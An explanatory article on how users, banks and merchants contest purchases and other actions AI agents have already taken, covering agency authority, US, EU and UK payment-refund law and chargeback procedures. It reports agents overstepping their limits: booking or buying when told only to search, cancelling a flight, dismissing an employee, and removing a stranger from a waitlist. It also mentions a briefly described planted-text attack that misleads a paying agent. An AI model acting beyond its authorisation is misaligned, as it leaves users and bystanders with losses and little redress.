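# Contesting Actions an AI Agent Has Already Taken

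## What changes when an agent acts instead of recommending?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf. It may buy goods, book travel, send messages, delete files or publish text. These actions can take effect before a person has looked at them, and someone may then object. Contesting a completed action means asking for redress, such as a reversal, a refund, a correction or compensation. The rules for doing so come mostly from payment, contract and liability law and from procedures for appealing decisions. Many of these rules are older than the AI agents people now try to apply them to.

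### One booking, four parties

A user tells an agent to find a hotel room for Friday night but not to book it. The agent books the last room in a small hotel for $600, non-refundable. The user learns of the booking from a confirmation email and wants her money back. The hotel, which received an ordinary booking with a valid card, faces a refund claim. Another traveller, who would have taken the room, finds the hotel full.

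The case is invented, but its outline comes from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). In that article, the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines telling an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent orders it anyway.

Four parties have a stake in the hotel room. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies or runs the agent. The counterparty is whoever the agent dealt with, in this case the hotel. The other traveller is a bystander, who neither used the agent nor dealt with it. Real cases often involve more parties. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a note on travel bots by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that one company may develop the bot, a second operate it and a third process the payments, and that it may be unclear whether the bot was acting for the traveller, the booking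 platform or the hotel.

These parties want different things, some of which conflict. The user wants the $600 back. The hotel wants the booking to stand, because it took the room off sale and cannot sell Friday night once it has passed. Refunding the user would not help the other traveller. While the room is still empty, he would be satisfied by a correction, in which the hotel cancels the booking and offers him the room. Later he can only ask for compensation, such as the extra $250 he paid for a room across town. The provider may be willing to repair the software, but will probably prefer not to pay any of them.

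How badly the wishes conflict depends on when the user complains. If the user complains on Tuesday, the hotel can resell the room and perhaps nobody loses anything. By Saturday, someone has to bear a $600 loss, and a refund only moves it from the user to the hotel.

### Advice and committed action

If the agent had only recommended the same room, as it was told to, the user could have read the word "non-refundable" and closed the window, losing a minute. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a chatbot's mistake an informational failure because the user notices the error and discards the output, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. They call an agent's mistake an operational failure because its effects persist after the conversation ends. The dividing line is when the agent commits the action, meaning that the action takes effect outside the agent's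 own system. For example, an agent commits an action when it sends an email, but not when it drafts one.

The contrast is not absolute, because people also follow bad advice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research in which people accepted an AI recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it. A careless user might have booked the $600 room herself, but she would have had the chance to decline, and the booking would have been her own act. When an agent commits the action, she loses that chance, whether or not she would have used it.

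The default outcome also changes. A user who does nothing after bad advice still has their money, and the room is still on sale, but once an agent has booked the room, the hotel has the money unless someone acts. Anyone who dislikes the result then has to take action, prove something, and wait.

When an agent makes a booking instead of recommending one, the customer has to notice it and find someone who will take responsibility for it. In an example from Morgan Lewis, the hotel might blame outdated information from the booking platform, the platform might blame the AI vendor, and the vendor might blame the customer's settings or an ambiguous prompt, and each explanation may be plausible.

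Proving what went wrong is harder when an agent acts, because no single company holds all the evidence. In Luitel's shirt example, the retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an agent that proceeds despite uncertainty typically doesn't log the assumption it made. There may therefore be no record of where things went wrong.

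Money Talks News' *The Hidden Catch behind Some 'Refundable' Travel Bookings* (2026) describes a retired attorney whose "refundable" hotel room became nonrefundable minutes after he booked it. He spent seven months trying to get his $3,228 back from the booking site. No agent was involved, and one case is little evidence of how long such disputes usually take. But he was a lawyer disputing a booking he had made himself, while the user in the hotel example would also have to establish whether the booking was hers.

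Shi and DiFranzo argue that agents leave the burden of proving and repairing errors with the people least able to inspect the process. They base this on 63 public documents about agents, only one of which clearly described a way to challenge an action, and they have no data from users or from people harmed. Their argument still seems right, except that the burden does not always fall on the user. If her bank takes the $600 back from the hotel, the hotel must then act, prove its case and wait. The bystander is usually in the worst position, because he may not know that an agent was involved and has no booking number to quote.

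### Three grounds of challenge

A complaint about an agent's action can rest on three grounds: the agent lacked authority, it had authority but chose badly, or the action was proper for the user but harmed someone else. The first two depend on the agent's authority, meaning its power to bind the user.

An agent has actual authority if the user granted it. A user who writes "book me any room in the centre for up to $700" has given the agent actual authority to book a $600 room there, even if she later dislikes the room.

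Apparent authority exists where the user's conduct led others to reasonably believe that she had authorized the agent. Suppose the user linked her card and her hotel account to the agent months ago, and has since let it make four bookings at the same hotel, all of which she paid for without complaint. The fifth time, she tells it only to look for a room, but it books one. The hotel cannot see her instruction, and the booking uses the same account and card in the same way as before, so the hotel has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority even though it lacked actual authority. The hotel's belief has to rest on something the user did, so the agent's assurance that it may book is not enough by itself.

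Many cases fall between these examples. Luitel describes how an application can hold an access token, a piece of data that a website accepts as proof of permission, which the user approved weeks earlier. The token still permits checkout even if today's instruction was to search and not buy. It is arguable whether handing over such a token, with no history of bookings, counts as conduct on which a hotel may reasonably rely. A provider may also state in its terms of use that the bot is a mere tool with no power to bind anyone. Morgan Lewis considers such labels relevant but not always decisive, because the design of the service, the claims made to the consumer and the confirmation process may count as well.

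**The agent lacked authority.** The hotel example in its basic form belongs here, since the user said not to book. A similar story has circulated about Instinct, a personal assistant that users connect to their credit cards. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), a user wrote on X that he had asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms and it cancelled the flight. A social media post repeated by a news site is weak evidence, but the pattern is not limited to one product. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take a starker example from a list of agent failures compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses. A manager asks a human-resources agent only for advice on handling an employee's poor performance, and the agent dismisses the employee. A refund would not help the manager,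 and the person who most needs redress is the employee.

**The agent had authority but chose badly.** Morgan Lewis imagines a traveller who asks a bot to book a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend. The bot books a non-refundable one in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight goes to Rome. The bot had permission to book a hotel, so the complaint is that it did the job badly. The hotel delivered exactly what it sold, so the traveller would more naturally complain to the bot's provider, which may reply that the traveller should have named the country.

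The choice between these two grounds affects whom the user can pursue. If the agent lacked authority, the user can challenge the purchase itself, and the hotel may lose its $600. If the agent only chose badly, the purchase stands and the user has to pursue the provider. The user therefore has a reason to argue that the agent lacked authority, while the hotel has a reason to argue that it chose badly, and the facts will often support both. Another law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), observes that users often delegate imprecisely, so a consumer who merely regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The trade publication PYMNTS, reporting the views of a third firm, Sheppard Mullin, gives the example of an agent that misreads a customer's preferences and buys a pricier product. The customer may call the charge unauthorized while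 the bank calls it valid. "Find a room but do not book it" is a very clear instruction, but people are more likely to type something like "Sort out somewhere for me to stay on Friday," which could support either account.

**The action was proper for the user but harmed someone else.** In another version of the hotel example, the user did ask for the booking and is delighted with the room. The other traveller is as badly off as before. He probably has no complaint worth making, because people lose the last room to a quicker buyer every day. He would need a further reason to complain, such as the agent taking a room he had already reserved or bypassing a rule that bound everyone else.

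In a similar case in Australia, an assistant making bookings at a gym removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, summarized the case in August and noted that the user had not explicitly approved this step (ASD, 2026). The agent could not reverse it. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* adds that the user moved from fourth place to third, that he told the agent to undo the change, and that the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back. Nobody appears to have told the stranger. Commentators have since disagreed about how far the user invited the result, because he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, although the first removal reportedly came before he asked. That dispute matters a good deal for the user's responsibility, but it doesn't change what the stranger lost.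 The case therefore falls under two grounds, since the user could say that the agent lacked authority, while the stranger need only say that it took his place.

The harmed person can also be someone who has a contract with the agent's user. Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, reports that American Airlines' rebooking system moves passengers off flights they could still have caught, with no human checking its work. The airline is the user here, and the system may be doing just what the airline wants. A passenger who loses a seat this way can at least point to the ticket as a contract, whereas the stranger at the gym had no contract with the agent's user.

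### Prevention and redress

The measures discussed so far offer redress after an agent has acted. Preventive measures include withholding the credit card, limiting what the agent may do, and making it stop to ask permission. The timing of a check matters more than the effort put into it. Shi and DiFranzo write that a check placed after payment "records consent too late".

For bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests that the bot get the user's confirmation of the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before a risky purchase. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a more general check. If the next step would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved, which they call an authority gap, the software around the agent should block it until the user approves. Their method also pauses for missing information and unconfirmed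 facts. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, it blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still got through. Some legitimate work also suffered, with usability on tasks the user had authorized ranging from 75 to 92 percent.

Counterparties can take precautions too. United (2026) announced in November that it would restrict third-party personal agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies, because they may cause "unintended purchases, account changes" or unwanted use of air miles. It also promised to tell customers where to get help if an agent takes an unintended action, so it evidently does not expect the restrictions to prevent every such action.

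Prevention will not replace redress, because preventive checks require the supervision that people delegate to avoid. Goodwin expects that making users review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but also make the product less attractive. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent. An approval step that fails to stop a bad booking can also weaken the traveller's claim for a refund. Morgan Lewis notes that a provider may resist paying when the traveller approved an accurate confirmation without reading it.

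Redress can fall short whether or not an action can be technically undone. Morgan Lewis points out that a refund of the hotel charge is little help if a last-minute replacement costs three times as much. Shi and DiFranzo observe that the remedy for a non-refundable ticket may have to be compensation, since there is no earlier state to restore. A confirmation screen gives only the user a chance to object. It would have helped a user who never wanted the room, but a user who did want it would have clicked "yes", and the other traveller would still have found the hotel full.

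## When can a user recover money an agent spent wrongly?

The simplest remedy is to return the purchase. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, expects people whose agent ordered the wrong bag or booked the wrong hotel to try returns or chargebacks (payment reversals through the card network). If the merchant refuses, as a hotel probably will with a non-refundable room, the user turns to her bank. What the bank owes her depends on how the agent paid. US law has one set of rules for debit cards and bank transfers, another for credit cards and a third for most business payments. Congress passed the law on electronic transfers in 1978, and its drafters were thinking of stolen cards and careless relatives rather than software that makes purchases.

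### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer can lose through an unauthorized transfer. They cover debit card payments, payment apps and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation, and its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* restate the definition, under which a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

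The user with the $600 hotel room seems to qualify. She told the agent not to book, so it had no actual authority, and she gets no benefit from a room she won't sleep in. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent had apparent authority.

However, the regulation contains an exclusion that probably defeats her claim. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account) to the person who made the transfer, unless she has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who receives a card and permission to make transfers, then exceeds that permission. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers until she notifies the bank.

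Suppose a man lends his brother a debit card to buy $40 of groceries, and the brother buys a $600 television. The man cannot recover the $600 from his bank, even if the brother admits he ignored the instruction. A user whose agent books a room against orders seems to be in much the same position as the man.

Goodwin takes this view and considers the position between users and their banks largely settled. In the firm's reading, if a consumer furnishes credentials so that an agent can pay, the law presumes that the payment is authorized, even when the agent goes beyond what she intended. "Presumes" is, if anything, too weak. A user can rebut a presumption with evidence, but her best evidence, the message telling the agent not to book, only shows that the agent exceeded its authority. Under the official comment, she bears the loss in that situation.

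### Is the agent a "person", and did the user hand over access?

The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a natural person or an organization. Software is neither, so a user could argue that she never furnished her card to a "person" and that the exclusion does not apply.

But the word "person" also appears in the main definition, which requires a person other than the consumer to initiate the transfer. The Act, as published by Justia, has the same wording in both places. If the agent is not a person, someone else must have initiated the payment. That could be the user, with the agent as her tool, in which case the payment was not unauthorized and she can't recover the money. It could also be the company that runs the agent, which counts as a person because it is an organization. But she gave that company her card, so she can't recover the money in that case either.

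She may do better by disputing that she furnished an access device. This argument is weak if she typed her card number and security code into the agent's settings. But some agents work inside a browser that already stores the card, and letting an agent use the browser is not obviously the same as giving it the card. Others pay with a token created for the agent alone. Under the CFPB text, an access device must be something the consumer may use to initiate transfers, and she may be unable to use the agent's token herself. This is probably her best argument from the wording, though a court might reply that she knowingly gave the agent access to the account and that the technical method makes no difference.

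According to the CFPB, a user has not furnished an access device if a fraudster tricks her into sharing her details. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, considers whether this could help users of faulty agents. He warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. In his example, an agent spends a customer's money on 260 chicken nuggets. He suggests that someone may have fraudulently induced the customer to hand over her card on the premise that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. That seems a stretch for an ordinary malfunction, since a provider whose product fails has not necessarily lied about it. The argument would be more convincing if the provider had advertised a purchase lock that it knew did not work. Lande also points out that the customer must show she received no benefit, which is easier with an unused hotel room than with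 food she has eaten.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, is less confident than Goodwin. Its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) leaves open whether a consumer who connects an agent has provided an access device. Goodwin still has the better reading of the text when an agent simply makes a mistake, but the doubts are more serious when a criminal is involved.

The CFPB gives the example of a consumer who shares her debit card details with a payment app, after which a fraudster hacks into her phone and uses the app to pay himself. The transfer is unauthorized even though she willingly gave the app her details. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to recover her money if a thief steals the login to her agent and books rooms for himself. The answer is less clear if the thief plants text on a web page that misleads the agent into paying him. He never has her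 card details, and the money is sent by the agent she gave them to. The Consumer Bankers Association raises the problem of a compromised agent but does not resolve it.

A user who no longer trusts her agent should tell her bank as well as the provider. Under the official comment, her liability for the agent's transfers ends when she notifies the bank, so changing a setting in the agent may not be enough. The notice protects her only against later payments.

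Banks have started to put their position in writing. In November 2026 Wells Fargo updated its online terms to say that customers are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). This term has limited force. According to the CFPB, no agreement can waive the rights the Act gives consumers, and a consumer's negligence cannot increase her liability. If the exclusion already leaves her with the loss, the bank does not need the term, and if the payment was legally unauthorized, the term cannot make her pay more than the Act allows.

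### What happens after the user complains to the bank

If a payment does count as unauthorized, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her loss to $50 if she notifies the bank within two business days of learning that her card or other access device is missing, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, there is no limit on her liability for transfers made after the 60 days that the bank shows a timely report would have prevented.

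The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner finds out that day but waits until Friday to report it. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is liable for $500, with $50 from Tuesday and $450 from Thursday. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner would have been liable for only $150.

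These limits suit a stolen card better than a disobedient agent, because a user who connected an agent has no lost or stolen card to report. The $50 and $500 limits also do not apply to a transfer made without an access device, for which the consumer owes nothing if she reports it within the 60 days. A user could therefore recover the full $600 if she persuades the bank that the payment was unauthorized and that her agent's token was not an access device.

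The procedure for resolving errors is useful even to a user with a doubtful claim. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives the timetable:

- The user reports the error, by phone or in writing, within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it.
- The bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it first credits the disputed amount to her account, and she may spend this provisional credit in the meantime. If the bank has reason to believe that the transfer was unauthorized, it may hold back up to $50.
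- For debit card purchases the 45 days become 90. The longer limit also applies to payments from outside the country and to new accounts.
- The bank reports its findings within three business days of finishing and corrects any error within one business day of finding it.

If the bank finds no error, it has to explain why in writing and provide the documents it relied on if she requests them. It can then take the provisional credit back.

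*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes this timetable as a "hard, external clock" that guidance on AI lacks. It gives the final limit as 45 days, but the limit for a hotel room bought with a debit card would be 90 days. The user may be able to use her $600 for most of that time and still lose it at the end.

The bank also has to investigate properly. According to the CFPB, it cannot require the user to contact the hotel first or delay the investigation until it receives a signed statement. In 2019 the CFPB took action against an institution that summarily rejected disputes because the customers had bought from the same merchant before. This could help a user whose agent had already made four bookings at the hotel that the user didn't dispute. The bank may consider those bookings, but it must investigate further before rejecting the claim.

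The bank also bears the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, so this burden could be hard to meet if the bank had to prove what she instructed. If the exclusion applies, however, the bank only has to show that she gave the agent access.

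### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z give a credit card user more ways to object. She can claim that the use of the card was unauthorized, that the bill contains an error, or that she has a good claim against the merchant.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use as use of a card by someone other than the cardholder, without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder can lose at most $50 to unauthorized use, and loses nothing if the person ordered over the internet with only the card number and other details printed on the card.

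Apparent authority matters here, unlike under Regulation E, and state law determines whether it exists. That hurts a user who has let her agent book at the same hotel before. But the definition doesn't exclude use by someone to whom the cardholder furnished the card. An official comment makes a cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given, but only if she both handed over the card and authorized purchases with it. A user who connected her card last week, has never let the agent buy anything and told it only to search can argue that she granted no purchasing authority for it to exceed. She would have much more difficulty with a debit card, because under Regulation E's text it is enough that she furnished the access device.

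The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent make purchases gives the agent authority in this sense. Participants at its symposium also debated whether traditional agency law applies to nonhuman agents at all. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which the benefit requirement defeated a cardholder's claim. He had received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account, and the court held that he could not claim unauthorized use because he had benefited. An issuer might argue that a user likewise benefits from the convenience of having an agent, but convenience is very different from a monthly payment, and the user does not benefit from a room she did not want.

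Billing errors include unauthorized charges, charges for goods or services that the consumer or her "designee" did not accept, and charges for goods or services that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lists examples such as the wrong quantity, late delivery and goods different from those agreed upon. A complaint about the quality of something the consumer accepted is not a billing error.

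Suppose a user wants a blue shirt. If the agent orders a blue one and the shop sends a green one, she has a billing error. If the agent mistakenly orders a green one and the shop sends it, the shop has delivered what it agreed to. She could refuse the parcel and claim that she never accepted the shirt, but the CFPB's example of a refusal involves goods that did not comply with the contract. A merchant could also argue that the agent was her "designee" and accepted on her behalf. For the hotel room, the user can point out that she never checked in, but the hotel can reply that it kept the room for her. State law decides what counts as acceptance, and the result is hard to predict.

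Goodwin thinks this ground gives consumers more room to back out of a purchase than debit card rules do. It also expects some consumers to abuse this ground by claiming they did not accept a purchase when they merely dislike it.

The user must send written notice within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, or 90 days at most. After that deadline, it cannot reverse a credit it has given the user, even if it finds new evidence that there was no error. While the dispute is open, the user may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report her as delinquent for doing so. A debit card user has already lost the money and has to wait for the bank to put it back.

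The user can also assert a claim against the merchant through the card issuer. She must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. The purchase must exceed $50 and, with some exceptions, must have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. She can claim only as much as she still owes on that purchase when she first raises the dispute, so paying the bill ends this right, though not her right to report a billing error.

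This route is useful only if she has a valid complaint about the hotel. If the agent had no authority to bind her, she can argue that she never made a contract with the hotel. If it merely chose the wrong Naples, she has no claim against the hotel.

Card networks often protect cardholders more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks have voluntarily dropped cardholders' liability for unauthorized transactions and added chargeback rights. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says a financial institution can often undo a purchase if the user believes the agent acted outside its authority. Many banks may well do this, but neither regulation makes the user's belief the test.

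### Payments by businesses

Regulation E protects only consumer accounts. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier by bank transfer usually falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form. Article 4A also covers wire transfers by consumers.

Under Article 4A, whether a customer can recover the money depends mainly on how the bank checked the payment order. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a digital key or a code sent to a second device. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. A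 company that gave its agent the key would struggle to prove this.

If a company's agent misreads an invoice and uses the correct key to send $60,000 to a former supplier, and the bank checks the key, the bank will almost certainly not have to refund the company. The company will have to ask the former supplier for the money back or make a claim against the agent's provider. A business that paid by credit card is somewhat better off, because Regulation Z's limit on liability for unauthorized use also protects organizations. But an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees may agree on different liability terms with the company.

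### Refunds in the EU and the UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she had agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud. She must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a record of her card being used is not necessarily enough.

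This looks more generous than US law, and PSD2 has no direct counterpart to the US exclusion for someone the consumer gave an access device to. But a bank can argue that the agent gave consent in the agreed form by using the user's credentials, and that the user broke her duty to keep them safe. A payer can bear up to €50 of an unauthorised payment made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. In the US, negligence does not increase her liability.

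EU banks must also normally ask the payer to confirm an online payment with two separate proofs of identity, and must tie the confirmation to the amount and the payee. If the user tapped "approve" on a screen showing €600 and the hotel's name, she will struggle to deny that she consented, whatever she had told the agent. If the bank did not require this check and the payment was unauthorised, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Some payments are exempt from the check, including many that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement.

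PSD2 also allows refunds for some payments that the user did authorise. If she approved a payment through a merchant without specifying the exact amount, and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to request a refund. A user who approved an open-ended hotel charge might be able to use this rule, but one who approved a charge of exactly €600 could not.

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 work the same way, but with a limit of £35 instead of €50. UK credit card users may also have a claim under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract if an item costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. There is no 100-mile limit, but the user still needs a valid claim against the seller. The UK's scam reimbursement scheme covers people whom a fraudster tricked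 into paying, so it does not help when an agent makes a mistake and no fraud is involved.

The EU plans to replace PSD2's rules on refunds with a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs a booking made in December 2026. The changes to liability mainly concern fraud, such as scams in which a criminal impersonates the customer's bank, and do not settle when an agent's payment counts as the user's own.

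For most goods, a European consumer has a much simpler remedy. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, she can withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she does not have to prove that the agent made a mistake or lacked authority. The trader refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, though she may have to pay to send the item back. Since June 2026, traders who sell online have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. The UK has a similar 14-day right to cancel. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so an American with the unwanted green shirt depends on the shop's returns policy.

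The right has exceptions that matter for agents. It does not cover passenger transport, or accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services booked for specific dates. Goods made to order and food that spoils quickly are also exempt. The exception for dated bookings protects hotels and similar businesses from late cancellations, but it means that a European user can easily return the shirt her agent bought but not the hotel room, which costs far more.

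### The $600 booking under each set of rules

The table assumes that the user connected her own card, told the agent to search but not to book, and never stayed in the room. For EU law, it assumes an equivalent booking in euros.

| Payment and ground | Deadline | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card: unauthorized transfer | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | Probably no refund, because she furnished the card. She may have the money provisionally during the investigation. |
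| US credit card: unauthorized use | 60 days after the first statement for the billing-error procedure; the $50 limit on liability does not depend on it | Uncertain. She has a fair chance if she never let the agent buy anything, and a poor one if she accepted similar bookings before. |
| US credit card: service not accepted or not delivered as agreed | Written notice within 60 days after the first statement | Uncertain. She never checked in, but the hotel kept the room available. |
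| US credit card: claim against the hotel through the issuer | Before she pays off the charge | Possible if the agent could not bind her and the booking meets the distance rule. |
| EU card: unauthorised payment | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | Uncertain if the agent paid alone. Probably no refund if she approved the amount and the hotel on her phone. |
| EU: right of withdrawal | 14 days | No refund, because the booking was for a specific date. |

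If the agent had permission to book but chose badly, the user loses most claims based on unauthorized payment. Under EU law, she could recover the money with little dispute if the agent had bought a $600 coat instead.

### What regulators have decided about agents

US regulators have not decided how these rules apply to agents. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. In November, Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents under Regulation E or Regulation Z. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that lawmakers discussed agents at a hearing in September.

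The Federal Trade Commission has taken a firmer line on companies, with chairman Andrew Ferguson saying that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His statement is useful to a customer harmed by a company's agent, but it doesn't settle whether a bank should refund a customer whose own agent overspent.

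Banks' own policies on liability for agents may force regulators to decide when users can recover their money. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether those policies are unfair. Some large banks are also trying to block agents from customers' accounts. Financial services lawyers told Law360, in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, that they expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation over consumer protection law.

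The UK is at an earlier stage. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, announced in March that it would consider whether agentic payments require new or different regulation, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). Chargeflow also lists a Treasury consultation on the subject. The EU's AI Act does not settle when users can recover their money. Chargeflow notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, does not include shopping agents, although duties to disclose the use of AI already apply. Disclosure that an AI system made the booking would not entitle the user to a refund.

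## Who pays when an agent's card purchase is charged back?

If the user with the $600 hotel room paid by card, her bank can try to recover the refund from the hotel through a chargeback. The law on refunds determines what the bank owes her, while the private rules of Visa or Mastercard determine whether the hotel has to repay the bank. The two outcomes can differ for the same booking.

### The path of a $600 chargeback

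A chargeback is formally a dispute between the issuer, which is the bank that gave the user her card, and the acquirer, which is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the hotel. According to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), only the issuer can start one, so the user first has to persuade her bank. The agent's provider is not a party to the dispute.

On Mastercard's network, the dispute can go through six steps:

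1. The user disputes the charge. The issuer picks a ground from Mastercard's list and attaches a reason code, a number that identifies the type of complaint.
2. The hotel gets 72 hours to settle the matter before the formal chargeback, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, a manual for dispute software.
3. If the hotel does not respond, the issuer makes the first chargeback. Mastercard debits $600 from the acquirer, which normally takes it from the hotel, and credits the issuer.
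4. The acquirer can accept the loss or contest it with the hotel's evidence, a step called second presentment. If it contests, Mastercard moves the $600 back. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2023) generally allows 45 days for this.
5. An issuer that still disagrees opens pre-arbitration. It has 45 days to do so, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*, a guide by a company that sells dispute services. The acquirer then has 30 days to reply and bears the loss if it stays silent.
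6. If the acquirer refuses to pay, the issuer has 10 days to give up or ask Mastercard to rule. The acquirer gets another 10 days to respond. The losing bank can appeal within 45 days of the ruling.

If both sides use all their time, Mastercard can't rule until about 140 days after the first chargeback. US law allows only 90 days to resolve a credit card billing error, so the hotel could win at arbitration after the user's refund has become final. The bank would then lose the $600.

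Contesting a chargeback to the final stage is expensive if the merchant loses. The payment processor Adyen warns merchants that they may owe a fee of up to $600 if Mastercard rules for the issuer, and Chargebacks911 puts the loser's fees at $500. A hotel that loses a dispute over a $600 charge at this stage could owe another $600 in fees, for a total loss of $1,200.

Visa relies more on automation. According to *Chargeback arbitration*, by the payment company Stripe, Visa can issue an automated decision, after which the merchant's side can respond only under certain conditions, such as having compelling evidence. The payments vendor Seamlesschex says Visa allows 120 days to file most disputes and 30 days for the merchant to respond at each stage.

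### Which reason code fits the hotel room?

Mastercard sorts chargebacks into four categories: fraud, payments the cardholder's bank didn't approve, processing errors such as duplicate charges, and complaints about goods or services, which it calls cardholder disputes. The bank approved the $600 payment and the hotel charged the card once, so the user has to choose between fraud and a cardholder dispute.

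To dispute the charge as fraud, she would need Mastercard's code 4837, "No Cardholder Authorization", or Visa's nearest equivalent, 10.4. For a cardholder dispute, Mastercard requires that the cardholder "engaged in the transaction". She must therefore claim either that she took no part in the booking or that she took part and the hotel let her down. Neither claim fits, because she set the agent to work, it acted against her instructions, and the hotel did nothing wrong.

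Fraud is probably her better choice, because she told the agent not to book. The hotel can respond with what the card networks call compelling evidence. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), which Mastercard sponsored, gives the example of a merchant showing that the customer logged in to an existing account from the same internet address as before and had the order shipped to the same place as an earlier, undisputed order. A hotel has no shipping address to compare, but four earlier bookings through the same account would help it. If the agent booked without an account, the hotel has much less evidence. An agent that runs on its provider's servers also connects from an internet address that may match neither the user's nor a thief's.

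If the user's bank confirmed her identity during the purchase, for example with a code sent to her phone, the acquirer can usually defeat a fraud chargeback. That leaves the dispute between the user and her bank.

The grounds for complaints about a service fit even less well. Visa's merchant guidelines (2024) include conditions for services not received (13.1), services not as described (13.3) and misrepresentation (13.5). But the hotel kept the room ready, the room matched its listing, and the hotel misled no one. Mastercard also has a ground for "no-show" hotel charges, but the user paid when the agent booked, so the hotel did not bill her for failing to arrive.

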